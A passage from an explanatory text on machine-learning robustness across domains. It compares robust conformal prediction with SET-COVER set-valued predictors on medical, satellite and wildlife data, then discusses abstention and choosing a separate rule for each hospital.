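All these measures assume that a rule must give one answer for every patient. Tsibulsky and colleagues argue that there may be no single answer that suits every domain, and that a diagnostic tool that is reliably 60% accurate everywhere may still be useless. Their predictors can therefore return several labels. A set of all the labels always includes the correct one but carries no information, so the goal is to keep the sets small while still including the correct label often enough in every domain. In their experiments, the set must include the correct label in at least 90% of the cases with each label.

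They compare two ways of doing this. Robust conformal prediction uses a model trained on pooled data to score each label. For each training domain, it finds the cutoff that would meet the 90% target, then includes a label in the set if its score passes any of these cutoffs. SET-COVER trains a network to keep the sets small, with a penalty for each domain and label that misses the target. The penalty grows while the network misses the target and shrinks once the network meets it.

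Each cell in the table gives the share of new domains that met the target, followed by the average number of labels per answer in a typical domain.

| Data and domains | Single labels | Robust conformal | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, by patient | 63%, 1.00 | 93%, 1.79 | 71%, 1.05 |
| Satellite images, by region and year | 8%, 1.00 | 43%, 1.17 | 72%, 1.10 |
| Wildlife cameras, by location | 71%, 1.00 | 86%, 2.00 | 82%, 1.01 |

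The benefit is clearest on the satellite images, where an average of one extra label per ten images raised the share of successful domains from 8% to 72%. On the tissue slides, robust conformal prediction did best, but it answered "tumor or no tumor" for at least 79% of the images in a typical domain. SET-COVER gave much more precise answers there, but its gain over single labels was smaller than the variation between runs.

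Even the best result for each dataset left between 7% and 28% of new domains below the target. Returning sets makes the goal easier to reach, but a new domain can still differ from all the training domains.

When there are only two possible labels, a prediction set that contains both amounts to abstaining, and a doctor has to make the diagnosis. Abstaining is useful when the doctor has time and the tool can detect its difficult cases. A tool that relies on a misleading feature may not detect them, because the feature looks the same in a domain where it indicates the wrong label.

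Abstention rates also need checking by domain. If a tool abstained on every patient at hospitals 9 and 10 and otherwise followed rule A, it would never be wrong, but it would give those two hospitals no diagnoses, which an error rate alone would not reveal. This is still much safer than misdiagnosing every patient there.

### A different rule for each domain

Choosing among the three rules requires a compromise because every hospital has to use the same one. If each hospital used its own best rule, the average error would be 0.03, the maximum would be 0.3 and the regret would be zero. No rule in the example comes close to this performance on all five measures.

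The California data suggest that local models can help in practice. Freni and colleagues also trained a model on each county and tested it on that county and every other one. Marin, San Francisco and San Mateo were consistently hard to predict with models trained elsewhere, but errors varied much less between counties when each model was tested on its own county.

As with fine-tuning, a small hospital may not have enough labeled data to learn its own rule, but it may have enough to choose between finished ones. If each of the ten hospitals tested A, B and C on its own patients and kept the best, hospitals 1–8 would use A, hospital 9 would use C and hospital 10 would use B. The maximum error would be 0.3, the same as B's, and the average would be 0.045, less than a quarter of C's. A network that can run such tests should therefore keep several good rules that fail in different places, even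 if none of them is acceptable everywhere.
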